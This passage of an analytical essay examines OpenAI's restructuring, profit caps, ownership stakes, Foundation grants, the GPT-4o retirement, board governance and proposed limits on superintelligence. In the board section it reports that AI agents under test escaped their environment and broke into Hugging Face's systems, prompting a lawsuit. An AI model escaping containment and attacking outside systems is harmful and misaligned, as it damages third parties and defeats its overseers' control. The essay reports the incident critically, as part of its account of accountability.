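Nobody receives profits yet, because OpenAI loses money. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, puts OpenAI's operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 at about $13.5 billion. OpenAI's owners have a claim on any future profits, which could be enormous if it builds AGI. In 2019 OpenAI promised its nonprofit nearly all of any profits that large. Since October 2025 the nonprofit has owned about a quarter of the company, and Microsoft, other investors and employees have owned the rest.

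### The capped-profit company

Under the profit caps OpenAI set in 2019, first-round investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. Any returns above the caps were "owned by the original OpenAI Nonprofit entity". OpenAI called this an important first step towards making sure that most of the value it created, "monetary or otherwise", would benefit everyone.

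An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most 100 times that, or $1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have been worth $5 billion, the investor kept $1 billion and the nonprofit received the other $4 billion. If the stake was worth $600 million, the investor kept it all and the nonprofit got nothing. With ordinary shares, the investor keeps the full amount in both cases.

The ceiling would therefore cost investors money only if OpenAI did better than almost any company in history. Its founders thought AGI might make that happen. Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that it would not be right for one group of investors to have that value.

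The nonprofit also had a claim on AGI itself. *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025), an open letter published in April 2025 by former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and economists, cites Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress that AGI technologies were reserved for the nonprofit to govern. Microsoft's contract gave Microsoft no right to them. According to the letter, the nonprofit could have provided subsidised access to AGI, or even handed control of it to a government.

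OpenAI negotiated a profit cap with each investor, so the limit was not always 100 times the investment, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post that collects what is known about the caps. In 2021 Altman said that the multiple was in "single digits now", apparently for new investors. In 2023 The Information and The Economist reported that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI never acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of 100 times an investment would rise to more than 600 times in ten years, so a patient investor might never have reached it.

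### Ordinary shares for everyone

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI swapped the capped claims for ordinary shares in a new company, OpenAI Group. It is a public benefit corporation, a business whose founding documents commit it to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the holdings on that day, when investors valued the company at about $500 billion:

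| Owner | Stake in October 2025 | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion |
| Current and former employees and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

Microsoft gained a lot from the exchange. A January 2023 memo by its president projected a $92 billion return on its $13 billion investment, according to JBizNews' *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial, Denies Nonprofit Promises*. The new agreement removed the caps on Microsoft's returns, and its shares in OpenAI were worth $135 billion on the day the deal closed, $43 billion more than the memo's figure. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft also keeps access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, now including AGI.

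Microsoft also receives a share of OpenAI's revenue. *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue sharing at $38 billion* (Reuters, May 2026) cites a report in The Information that the two companies had agreed to limit these payments to a total of $38 billion. The payments depend on sales, so Microsoft can collect them while OpenAI is losing money, whereas the Foundation has no such income.

The Foundation also has a warrant, which is a right to buy more shares later at a set price. It is worth using only if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. If OpenAI issued no new shares, it would then be worth over $5 trillion in 2040. If the share price reached twice the set price, the Foundation could buy each share for half its value. OpenAI promises the Foundation "significant additional equity" if the price rises more than tenfold, but doesn't give the number of shares, so outsiders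 can't work out how much of the company's gains the Foundation would receive through the warrant.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who protect charitable assets in their states, reviewed the exchange for nearly a year and let it go ahead. In May 2026, a jury sided with OpenAI against Musk. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers had argued that he knew about the plans for a for-profit company and sued too late. Musk said he would appeal, but the ownership terms stand for now.

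### Funding rounds and the stock market

The Foundation's stake has almost certainly fallen below 26%, because issuing new shares to raise money reduces the percentage held by anyone who doesn't buy them. In March 2026, OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. If it issued new shares for the full amount, investors in the round received about 14% of the company and the Foundation's stake fell to roughly 22%.

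The Foundation's exact stake depends partly on Amazon. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that Amazon promised $50 billion, but $35 billion of this depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. Without that $35 billion, the Foundation would have about 23%. Shares for employees would lower its stake a little further.

The Foundation's percentage stake has shrunk, but its value has grown. At a valuation of $852 billion, its 22% was worth about $190 billion, up from $130 billion five months earlier. OpenAI is now trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which would reduce the stake by less than half a percentage point and bring its value to around $275 billion. These valuations are based on prices that investors paid or that OpenAI hopes they will pay, and they can fall. In September OpenAI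 was seeking a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, which would have made the Foundation's stake worth over $30 billion more on paper than it would be at $1.25 trillion.

Nvidia and SoftBank each invested $30 billion in OpenAI. Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft also sell it chips or computing power, so they earn money from its spending before it makes any profit. They can benefit financially from these sales even if OpenAI never pays its shareholders anything.

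OpenAI announced on June 8 that it had submitted a confidential draft filing for a stock market listing but had not decided when to go ahead, as Wehner (2026) reports in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. It has since moved the offering to the first half of 2027, according to Radar Digital. A listing would let anyone with savings and a brokerage account buy a share, and many people would own shares through their pension funds. Ownership would be broader than it is now, but it would still depend on how much people can invest, so a family in Malawi that uses the free version of ChatGPT and has no money to invest would own no shares.

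### Caps or shares?

Whether the exchange left the nonprofit better off depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. Let C be the most that all the capped investors and employees could receive in total, and V the total that the company yields to everyone with a claim on it. Under the caps, the nonprofit would have received V − C if V was larger than C, and nothing otherwise. A 26% stake is worth 0.26V. The two arrangements pay the same when V − C = 0.26V, or V = C/0.74. The caps are better for the nonprofit above that point, and the shares are better below it.

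C isn't public. The financial columnist Matt Levine put it at about $272 billion. Mowshowitz, who cites this estimate in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, thinks it was too low. If Levine was right, the break-even point was $368 billion, well below what OpenAI was worth when it made the exchange, and Microsoft's projected $92 billion would have been about a third of C.

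But C would have grown if OpenAI had kept raising money under caps. Even with a cap of only five times the investment, the $122 billion round would have added $610 billion to C. The reported 20% annual increase would have raised Levine's figure to about $1.7 trillion by 2035. So the table below also shows what the nonprofit would receive if C were $1 trillion, which would put the break-even point at $1.35 trillion. The table's amounts are in billions of dollars, and its last column leaves out dilution and the warrant.

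| Total yield (V) | Nonprofit under caps, C = 272 | Nonprofit under caps, C = 1,000 | Nonprofit with 26% of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 52 |
| 500 | 228 | 0 | 130 |
| 1,250 | 978 | 250 | 325 |
| 5,000 | 4,728 | 4,000 | 1,300 |
| 30,900 | 30,628 | 29,900 | 8,034 |

At the valuation OpenAI is seeking now, whether the nonprofit gained or lost depends on C. With Levine's figure for C, it gave up two-thirds of its money, while with C at $1 trillion it gained. For very large values of V, C hardly matters because the capped claims become a small part of the total. The nonprofit then goes from owning nearly everything to owning a quarter.

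The journalist Garrison Lovely calculated the $30.9 trillion figure from the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI could be worth to the world. Microsoft would have received less than 1% of that sum under the old terms, while its October 2025 stake would entitle it to 27%. This is the right kind of case to examine because the Charter's promise is about AGI, though Mowshowitz finds the calculation "deeply silly" and nobody should plan around it. Under the caps, the nonprofit would have received the least if OpenAI became an ordinary successful company and the most if it built AGI. With its shares, the nonprofit would receive more than before in the first case and much less in the second, apart from whatever the warrant restores.

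A fair comparison also has to account for risk, because nobody knows how much OpenAI will yield. Suppose $200 billion and $800 billion are equally likely. With C at $272 billion, the nonprofit would receive either nothing or $528 billion under the caps, an average of $264 billion. With the shares, it would receive either $52 billion or $208 billion, an average of $130 billion. A cautious charity might accept a lower average to be sure of receiving something, but giving up about half is a lot for that protection.

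One advantage of the shares is that the nonprofit can sell them before AGI transforms the economy, when the money could still pay for preparations. Under the caps, the nonprofit was last to be paid, so its money might have arrived only after that transformation. OpenAI had itself warned investors that nobody could be sure "what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

According to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, Altman also seemed to defend the exchange by arguing that many companies would build AGI, so none would make the trillions that OpenAI once expected. In that case the nonprofit gave up less than it appeared to. Competition may well keep V down. But investors insisted on removing the caps, so they evidently thought there was some chance of profits large enough for the caps to matter.

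### Twenty dollars each

The OpenAI Foundation is now the largest charity in the United States by assets. Its tax filing, which the New York Times obtained and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) excerpts, values its holdings at $167 billion at the end of 2025. These holdings consisted of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. The foundation started 2025 with about $14 million.

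The Foundation's $167 billion, divided equally among the world's 8.3 billion people, would give each person about $20, once. If the Foundation kept the capital and spent 5% of it a year, it could spend about a dollar a year on each person. That is roughly the rate American law requires of private foundations, though the Foundation isn't legally one. Even if the public owned all of OpenAI, valued at $1.25 trillion, an equal division would give each person only about $150. The average American user valued one month of AI tools at nearly that much.

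At OpenAI's present size, the products plausibly matter more to most users than the profits. But if AGI led OpenAI to yield $30.9 trillion, a 26% stake would be worth about $970 for every person on Earth. Under the old caps, with C at $272 billion, the nonprofit would have received about $3,700 per person. The Foundation has no plan to divide its wealth equally among everyone, so these figures show only the scale of what it could do.

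### What the Foundation has spent

When it received its shares, the Foundation promised an initial $25 billion for health and "AI resilience". For health, Taylor listed open datasets and funding for scientists. He used "AI resilience" to mean practical defences against the risks of AI, comparable to the cybersecurity industry that grew up around the internet. He gave no deadline for spending the money.

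The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, to more than 200 organisations. Nearly all of it seems to have come from a single $40.5 million round for nonprofits, described in The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The average grant was about $200,000, which is a lot for a community group, but the total was only about 0.025% of the Foundation's assets at the end of the year. However, the Foundation had owned the shares included in those assets for only two months.

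Spending has risen sharply since. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that the Foundation approved $1 billion in grants over the eight months to early December 2026 and had paid out several hundred million dollars. At that pace it would need almost 17 years to commit the full $25 billion. New foundations usually speed up once they have staff, and this one was still recruiting in August.

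The OpenAI Foundation now has a third programme, for civil society and philanthropy, alongside life sciences and AI resilience. The projects it announced in September include public data for health research, AI forecasting for smallholder farmers and an effort to broaden AI's benefits through voice. A farmer who gets a better forecast, or a patient whose treatment came out of an open dataset, doesn't need a ChatGPT account. The Foundation could therefore help some of the people OpenAI's products don't reach, though it's too early to tell how many.

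During Musk's lawsuit, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he wasn't aware of any full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026 and couldn't name any grants or research it had produced. The tax filing shows that the nonprofit did make grants, but his testimony suggests that it played only a small part in the business of its largest outside investor.

The Foundation can't spend most of its wealth directly. OpenAI has no profits to pay shareholders, so the Foundation must sell shares, borrow against them or rely on donations. At the end-of-2025 valuation, raising $25 billion would mean selling about 15% of its holdings. Selling shares funds useful work now but reduces what the public would receive if OpenAI built AGI later. A stock market listing would make selling easier but wouldn't remove this trade-off.

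### The argument over the exchange

OpenAI argues that the exchange gave the nonprofit a very large endowment at once and gave the company a structure that let it raise the capital to pursue the mission. Taylor wrote that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", and that its stake would be worth more the better OpenAI did as a business. The board approved the terms unanimously after hearing from independent financial advisers, though OpenAI hasn't published the advisers' calculations.

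OpenAI did need capital. Within five months of the exchange it had raised $122 billion, almost a thousand times what donors had given it in cash. If the caps would have made such a round impossible, V would have been smaller under them, and the comparison in the table is biased against the shares. With C at $272 billion, a capped company that yielded $500 billion would have left the nonprofit $228 billion. For a 26% stake to be worth as much, the uncapped company has to yield $877 billion, or 75% more. That is demanding but not absurd in an industry where the company with the most computing power can pull ahead.

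Mowshowitz accepts that new investors might have refused to buy capped shares, but argues that this was no reason to lift the caps for existing investors, who had already put their money in and gave nothing further in return. OpenAI could have offered ordinary shares to new investors and kept the caps on Microsoft and the early investors.

OpenAI said in a court filing, quoted by Hedley and colleagues, that investors in its most recent rounds had insisted on terms that would release them from some of their funding commitments, or let them take their money back with interest, if OpenAI failed to simplify its structure. Mowshowitz dismisses the threat of refunds, since nobody who had bought in at a valuation below $200 billion would want the original money back when the company was worth $500 billion. That seems right, but investors who had promised more money could still have refused to send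 it. However, OpenAI had agreed to those terms, which makes it hard to treat them as pressure imposed from outside.

Mowshowitz estimates that the nonprofit lost more than $250 billion, and possibly more than $500 billion. With Levine's C and V at $500 billion, the valuation at the time, the simple formula gives a loss of only $98 billion. With V at $1 trillion, the valuation at which OpenAI was then reportedly considering a listing, the loss would be $468 billion. So his estimate either assumes that OpenAI was going to be worth much more than investors were paying for it, or gives a lot of weight to the most extreme outcomes. "Theft" is also a strong word for a transaction that two attorneys general reviewed. But even $98 billion would be more than the endowment of any private foundation in the country.

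*Not for Private Gain* came out six months before the final terms and opposed an earlier plan that would have removed both the profit caps and the nonprofit's control of the company. Its signatories included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, and Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, both economists. They warned that profits above the caps would reportedly go to investors, which might be "a massive reallocation of wealth from humanity at large". They asked the attorneys general to keep the caps, ensure that AGI itself would belong to the nonprofit, and obtain OpenAI's internal estimates of what the profits above the caps were worth.

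OpenAI had promoted its plan by saying that it would create one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history. Hedley and colleagues pointed out that the nonprofit was already rich, because it was entitled to everything above the caps, and would only be exchanging one valuable claim for another. Their argument also applies to the deal that OpenAI eventually made. The $130 billion was the price of giving up the nonprofit's claim to everything above the caps, and calling it a gift to philanthropy ignores whether that price was high enough.

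The signatories thought no price could make up for the nonprofit's loss of control. They argued that money for health care and education, though welcome, serves a different purpose from OpenAI's mission. They compared the plan to a nonprofit for the safe development of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 and spending the proceeds on other good causes. The comparison fits the final deal less well, since the Foundation kept the power to appoint the company's board and its spending on AI resilience is close to the original purpose. But the signatories lost on the money, because the profit caps are gone, as is the rule that kept AGI from Microsoft.

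Lévesque argues that AI companies "move to the beat of the market" whatever their legal structure. Her November 2026 report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the power of large technology companies, covers OpenAI as well as Alphabet, an ordinary corporation, and Anthropic, a public benefit corporation with a trust attached. The history of the caps fits her argument well. OpenAI introduced them when it needed its first billions, reportedly agreed to let them rise when it needed more, and abolished them when it needed tens of billions.

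Her argument can also be used to defend the exchange. If investors with enough leverage can always renegotiate a promise that would deny them a fortune, the nonprofit's claim to everything above the caps was never worth as much as the formula suggests. Ordinary shares are harder to take away, because Microsoft, Amazon and the employees hold the same kind and would object to any rule that made them worth less. Mowshowitz, by contrast, doubts that OpenAI will honour even the warrant, since it went back on the caps. The warrant is the part of the deal most like the old promise, because it would cost the other shareholders a great deal if OpenAI became immensely valuable. It runs until 2040, and OpenAI will probably need to raise money from investors many more times before then.

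## Who decides how the technology is built and used?

OpenAI promised in its Charter not to enable uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". That promise mainly concerns control, so cheap products and a generous charity wouldn't be enough to keep it. Users largely decide what to do with ChatGPT and have some influence over how its models behave, but OpenAI alone decides which models to build, release or withdraw.

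### What users can decide for themselves

Users can ask ChatGPT for a wedding speech or a business plan without anyone's approval. They can also change its manner, for instance by choosing a friendlier style or turning down its enthusiasm. OpenAI forbids some uses and reserves some models for people it has vetted, but the choices users have within those limits may be all the control many people want.

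The Model Spec, which OpenAI has published since 2024, sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's own rules take priority, followed by the instructions of developers who build on the models, then those of users. A user can ask for a blunter answer but can't cancel a rule that OpenAI has placed above user instructions. Publication at least lets outsiders see and criticise the rules, a benefit that OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also mentions.

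### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI added the GPT-4o model to the free version of ChatGPT in May 2024. It removed the model in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying subscribers after users objected. Some users had told OpenAI that they needed more time to move their work to another model and that they liked GPT-4o's warmth.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It explained that newer models had more personality and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. But The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that OpenAI had brought the model back only for subscribers, so most users couldn't have chosen it. If 5% of users subscribed, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users that month, so 0.1% could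 mean several hundred thousand people.

A petition to keep GPT-4o gathered almost 21,000 signatures, according to TechRadar's *'I'm grieving'* (2026). In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #keep4o movement accused OpenAI of breaking promises about how long the model would last and how much notice users would get. Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed nearly 1,500 posts from the week the model was first removed. More than a third of the posts described the chatbot as more than a tool, and 22% described it as a companion, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o model*.

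OpenAI went ahead and retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Less than four weeks later, it also retired GPT-5.1, which it had offered alongside GPT-5.2 as an improved replacement, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, but OpenAI scheduled the earliest version to shut down on October 23, 2026, along with sixteen other models. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) reports that the shutdown included versions that developers had fine-tuned, meaning trained further on their own examples. These developers had supplied the data and paid for the training, but the resulting models existed only on OpenAI's servers. The remaining versions of GPT-4o will leave the API on January 14, 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

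The campaign was still going in October, when users filled Altman's online question-and-answer session with requests for GPT-4o's return. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) describes a new proposal by a supporter who posts as BlueBeba, who complained that OpenAI considered the model too outdated to offer but too valuable to give away. Under the proposal, OpenAI would release GPT-4o's trained parameters but keep its data and methods secret.

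OpenAI had reasons to withdraw GPT-4o besides low use. Small (2026), in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*, reports that several wrongful-death lawsuits mention the model and that critics considered it dangerous. Keeping old models running also costs money. A public body with the power to decide might well have withdrawn GPT-4o too, and perhaps sooner.

But no such body exists, and users had nobody outside the company to appeal to. They could complain or cancel their subscriptions. Doing so brought the model back for paying users in August 2025, but not for free users, and it didn't bring the model back for anyone in February 2026. Users are now in a similar dispute with OpenAI over ChatGPT's older voice modes, which the company plans to retire on December 11, a month after announcing the decision. Some users depend on Standard Voice Mode because of a disability or for their work, according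 to the petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026).

### Asking the public how models should behave

OpenAI has tried harder to consult people about how its models behave than about which models it offers. In May 2023 its nonprofit announced ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in "setting up a democratic process" for deciding what rules AI should follow (*Democratic inputs to AI*, 2023). Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied.

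Some of the results were encouraging. One team, Collective Dialogues, asked Americans to work out guidelines for AI on divisive subjects, including vaccines. Every guideline it produced had the support of more than 72% of Democrats, of independents and of Republicans. Two teams found that participants became more confident that the public could help guide AI.

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports several difficulties in consulting the public about AI. Participants' opinions often changed from one day to the next. People recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI than others. Most teams struggled to reach people with poor internet access, who are also the least able to use ChatGPT. In the Philippines, the news organisation Rappler held discussions in person but found that speech-recognition software worked poorly with the local languages.

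OpenAI responded by setting up a team to build public input into its models. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions earlier pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and OpenAI published a larger exercise in August 2025. In that exercise, more than 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, ranked four possible answers to each of a series of sensitive questions. An AI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, so that OpenAI could see where its rules differed from people's preferences.

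People agreed with the AI's rankings about 80% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds if OpenAI compared the answers two at a time, as its reference to "pairwise preferences" suggests, because random rankings would then have agreed half the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, the subjects on which a single company's rules most need public support.

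OpenAI then looked for rule changes that would reduce the disagreement. A researcher drafted some and an AI model drafted others. OpenAI staff decided which to accept, weighing people's preferences against safety policy, practical limits and product changes already under way. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), they adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI also warned that it was less likely to change rules that ranked higher in its order of authority.

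OpenAI acknowledged the weaknesses of this method. It chose the questions itself, accepted only people who could read English, and never asked participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. It admitted that such an automated process might not have enough legitimacy. The sample was also tiny, at about one person for every 700,000 weekly users, although a well-chosen sample of 1,000 can represent a large population.

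A larger sample wouldn't have changed who made the decisions. OpenAI wrote in the same post that "no single person or institution" should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, but OpenAI itself chose the questions, interpreted the answers and ruled on the proposals. It would have shared control if it had promised in advance to adopt any change that a large enough majority supported, or to let an outside panel settle disputes. The exercise was closer to good market research, and it probably improved the rules.

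### The nonprofit commission

In early 2025 OpenAI asked a commission of civic leaders to advise on the future of its nonprofit. The members included Dolores Huerta, who co-founded the union that became the United Farm Workers, and Robert Ross, a former head of a large Californian health foundation. OpenAI was under pressure over its restructuring at the time, and it cited the commission in its May letter to California's attorney general as evidence of its engagement with the nonprofit world.

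The Commission to Advise OpenAI’s Nonprofit (2025) reported on July 16, after three months of talks with more than 500 people and 100 organisations. It wrote that in practice "all" too often "ends up meaning 'some'", and it wanted fairness to include a say in AI's direction as well as access to tools. It had three main recommendations:

- The nonprofit should spend money on closing economic gaps, starting with fast emergency grants to community groups, and should look into "AI dividend strategies".
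- Ordinary people should be able to take part in AI's "design, deployment, and decisions".
- The nonprofit should change how philanthropy works, for example by sending OpenAI's researchers to help charities use AI.

The commission also urged OpenAI to strengthen the nonprofit's independence. It attributed to the Charter the phrase "widely and evenly distributed", which comes from OpenAI's tax filings and is more generous than the Charter's wording. The commission's consultation was entirely American, so it could represent only a small part of "all of humanity".

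OpenAI has most visibly followed the recommendation about money. The $40.5 million that the nonprofit gave to community organisations in 2025 fits it well, as does the Foundation's later programme for civil society. The nonprofit also kept control of the company, but OpenAI had already decided that in May, two months before the commission reported. OpenAI has done much less on participation. The Foundation hasn't given users or community groups a seat on its board or a vote on any decision about the products.

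### Who appoints the board

The OpenAI Foundation's board appoints every director of the company and can remove them at any time. Anyone who bought shares after a stock market listing would have no say in choosing directors. This protects OpenAI from a takeover by investors, but it leaves the choice of directors to eleven people who also choose their own successors.

*OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical scorecard, points out that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. When these nine, who include Altman, supervise the company on behalf of humanity, they are mostly supervising themselves. The restructuring agreement required a second director to sit only on the Foundation's board, alongside Zico Kolter, who chairs its Safety and Security Committee. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and government adviser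 who had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. He is well qualified to challenge the company on safety.

The two other directors appointed in 2026 are David Vélez, who runs the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY. Both companies are prominent OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). Neither the public nor ChatGPT's ordinary users chose Vélez or Vince, though both may be excellent directors.

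The public's most direct influence comes through the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whom voters in those states elect. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company to publish the Charter as the principles it will follow, so the clause on concentrated power still formally applies. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to change the company's mission or giving up its right to appoint directors. The company must also report publicly on its mission at least once a year. Users in India or Brazil can't vote for either attorney general, and they can't sue to enforce an agreement they aren't party to.

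On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Kolter's committee can stop a release, and he testified in the Musk trial that it had formally asked for a delay twice and met no resistance. That makes it a working check on the company. However, OpenAI hasn't said publicly how broadly it interprets "safety and security". Prices, free-tier limits and the retirement of a popular model probably fall outside the term, and on those subjects directors can weigh investors' interests.

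In September, Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Two months earlier, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took a week to realise that its agents were responsible. California's attorney general has since sued both the Foundation and the company, and the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable. Elected officials can hold OpenAI to account in court for breaking the law, but only after it has done so.

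Formal power over a board may also give less control than it seems to. In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman, and within five days they had to take him back because nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. The board had complete formal authority, but it couldn't run the company without its staff and its largest investor.

### Running a model without permission

People who have their own copy of a model can make some of these decisions themselves. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download, modify and run. The smaller one runs on a well-equipped laptop. In October OpenAI added versions adapted for moderating online content. OpenAI can't raise the price of these models, change how an existing copy behaves or retire them on two weeks' notice. If GPT-4o had been an open-weight model, its admirers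 could have kept using it on their own hardware or through another company that hosted it.

But OpenAI's most powerful models are still closed, as Wheatley (2026) notes in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*. Owners of a gpt-oss model therefore have full control of a system much weaker than ChatGPT, over which subscribers have very little control. The larger gpt-oss model also needs a powerful, expensive graphics processor, so people who can barely afford a phone would still depend on somebody else's servers.

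Misuse is also harder to stop when many people have their own copies of a model. The copies are hard to recall, a problem OpenAI raised in 2020, and anyone who has one can train it to stop refusing requests. Releasing GPT-4o permanently would satisfy the campaigners and protect users from the company's decisions, but nobody could then withdraw the model or correct every copy, even if the people suing OpenAI are right that it contributed to deaths.

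A business that dislikes OpenAI's terms can switch to an open-weight model, and the more capable those models are, the less OpenAI can impose on its customers, including those who never switch. Most of the large Chinese AI companies release open-weight models. Wheatley considers these as good as the best closed models, though that may overstate their quality.

### Does wide use spread power?

In August 2026, Altman told the podcaster David Senra that he feared a future in which a handful of companies or people controlled AI and everyone else lost their voice. "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future", he said, with society and the models evolving together. On this view, millions of people each decide what AI is good for, companies adapt to what they learn, and nobody has to impose a plan.

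Altman also thought that fear of AI could concentrate power, because people frightened of losing control might give up a great deal of liberty for safety. Wheatley took this as a reference to Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, who favours more regulation. Altman has a point, because a rule that let only three approved laboratories run powerful AI might prevent accidents but would give those laboratories enormous power.

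The objection is that widespread use of a hosted product also gives its supplier power. If a million shopkeepers do their accounts with ChatGPT, each still makes decisions about their own shop, but OpenAI can change the tool for all of them in an afternoon, and they depend on it more as they do less of the work themselves. OpenAI learns from how they use ChatGPT, but using it isn't the same as telling OpenAI what to do. OpenAI treated low use of GPT-4o as a reason to remove the model, and users couldn't contest the usage figure or the conclusion OpenAI drew from it.

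How much this matters depends on how easily people can leave. It's fairly easy now. The average American AI user uses more than two AI tools, and someone who only asks for recipes can switch in a minute. It's harder for a company whose fine-tuned model exists only on OpenAI's servers, and it will be harder for people whose personal agent has stored years of their history and can access their bank and email accounts. The "personal AGI" that OpenAI wants to give everyone would be more useful than a chatbot, but also harder to leave unless people could take its memory to another provider.

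Wide use of ChatGPT can shift power from large institutions to individuals while also increasing OpenAI's own. A billion users would be in a strong position only if they had several good alternatives. OpenAI accepts part of this, since its April 2026 principles treat wider access alone as insufficient, according to Tech2's *AI should not concentrate power in a few hands*.

### Who would set limits on superintelligence?

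OpenAI's latest proposal on control concerns how powerful AI should become. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

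They proposed two principles for all leading laboratories. The first is that superintelligence should be limited in how capable it becomes relative to people, though the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second is that developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. For the first threshold, the test should be whether people can still reliably monitor what a model is doing.

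Altman and Brockman wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obeyed it or what would happen to one that didn't. They also didn't mention government, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. Amodei had published detailed proposals for legislation a few hours earlier. The omission leaves "society" without any means of deciding, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI wants to keep governments out, since Altman had asked the UN Security Council in September to support shared international standards.

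Measurement raises a similar problem, because for now OpenAI itself supplies the evidence of whether it has reached the limit it would have to obey. It suggests tracking capability partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. But it calculated its published scores on its private code, so outsiders can't check them.

OpenAI showed that it can restrain itself when it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". It argues that shared rules would stop careful companies from falling behind, which is a sound reason for rules that bind everyone. But OpenAI decided for itself when to pause and resume, and nothing in the proposal would give that decision to anyone else.

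OpenAI has publicly said it would give up superintelligence under some conditions, so the education writer Stephen Downes was too harsh when he called its statement a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". But the limits could turn out to be very loose, because they would rise as human abilities grow, and OpenAI often describes AI as something that increases what people can do. If abilities people have only with AI's help count as human abilities, each new product OpenAI releases could become an argument for raising the limit on the next one.

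## Would access still share the gains if AI did most of the work?

The people who gained from AI in the experiments so far, such as the customer-support agents in the Philippines, used it in jobs they already had. The Charter's promise is about AGI, which would by definition outperform people at most paid work, so many of those jobs may no longer exist by the time OpenAI has to keep that promise. OpenAI could still offer ChatGPT for free, but people who had lost their jobs would need another source of income to pay for food and rent.

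Most people now pay for goods and services by working. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the rest, which goes to the owners of land, buildings, machines and companies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that the labour share in the United States stayed at around 60% for over a century. It has fallen lately. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Patel, reports that the capital share of American businesses outside farming has risen as high as 44%, leaving 56% for labour. The capital share of the whole economy is lower and has risen less.

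Economists disagree about the causes. They have blamed automation, imports, weaker unions and the market power of the largest companies, and some of the change may come from how statisticians count housing and the income of the self-employed. Much of the American decline came before ChatGPT's release, so AI can't have caused most of it.

### A tool or a replacement

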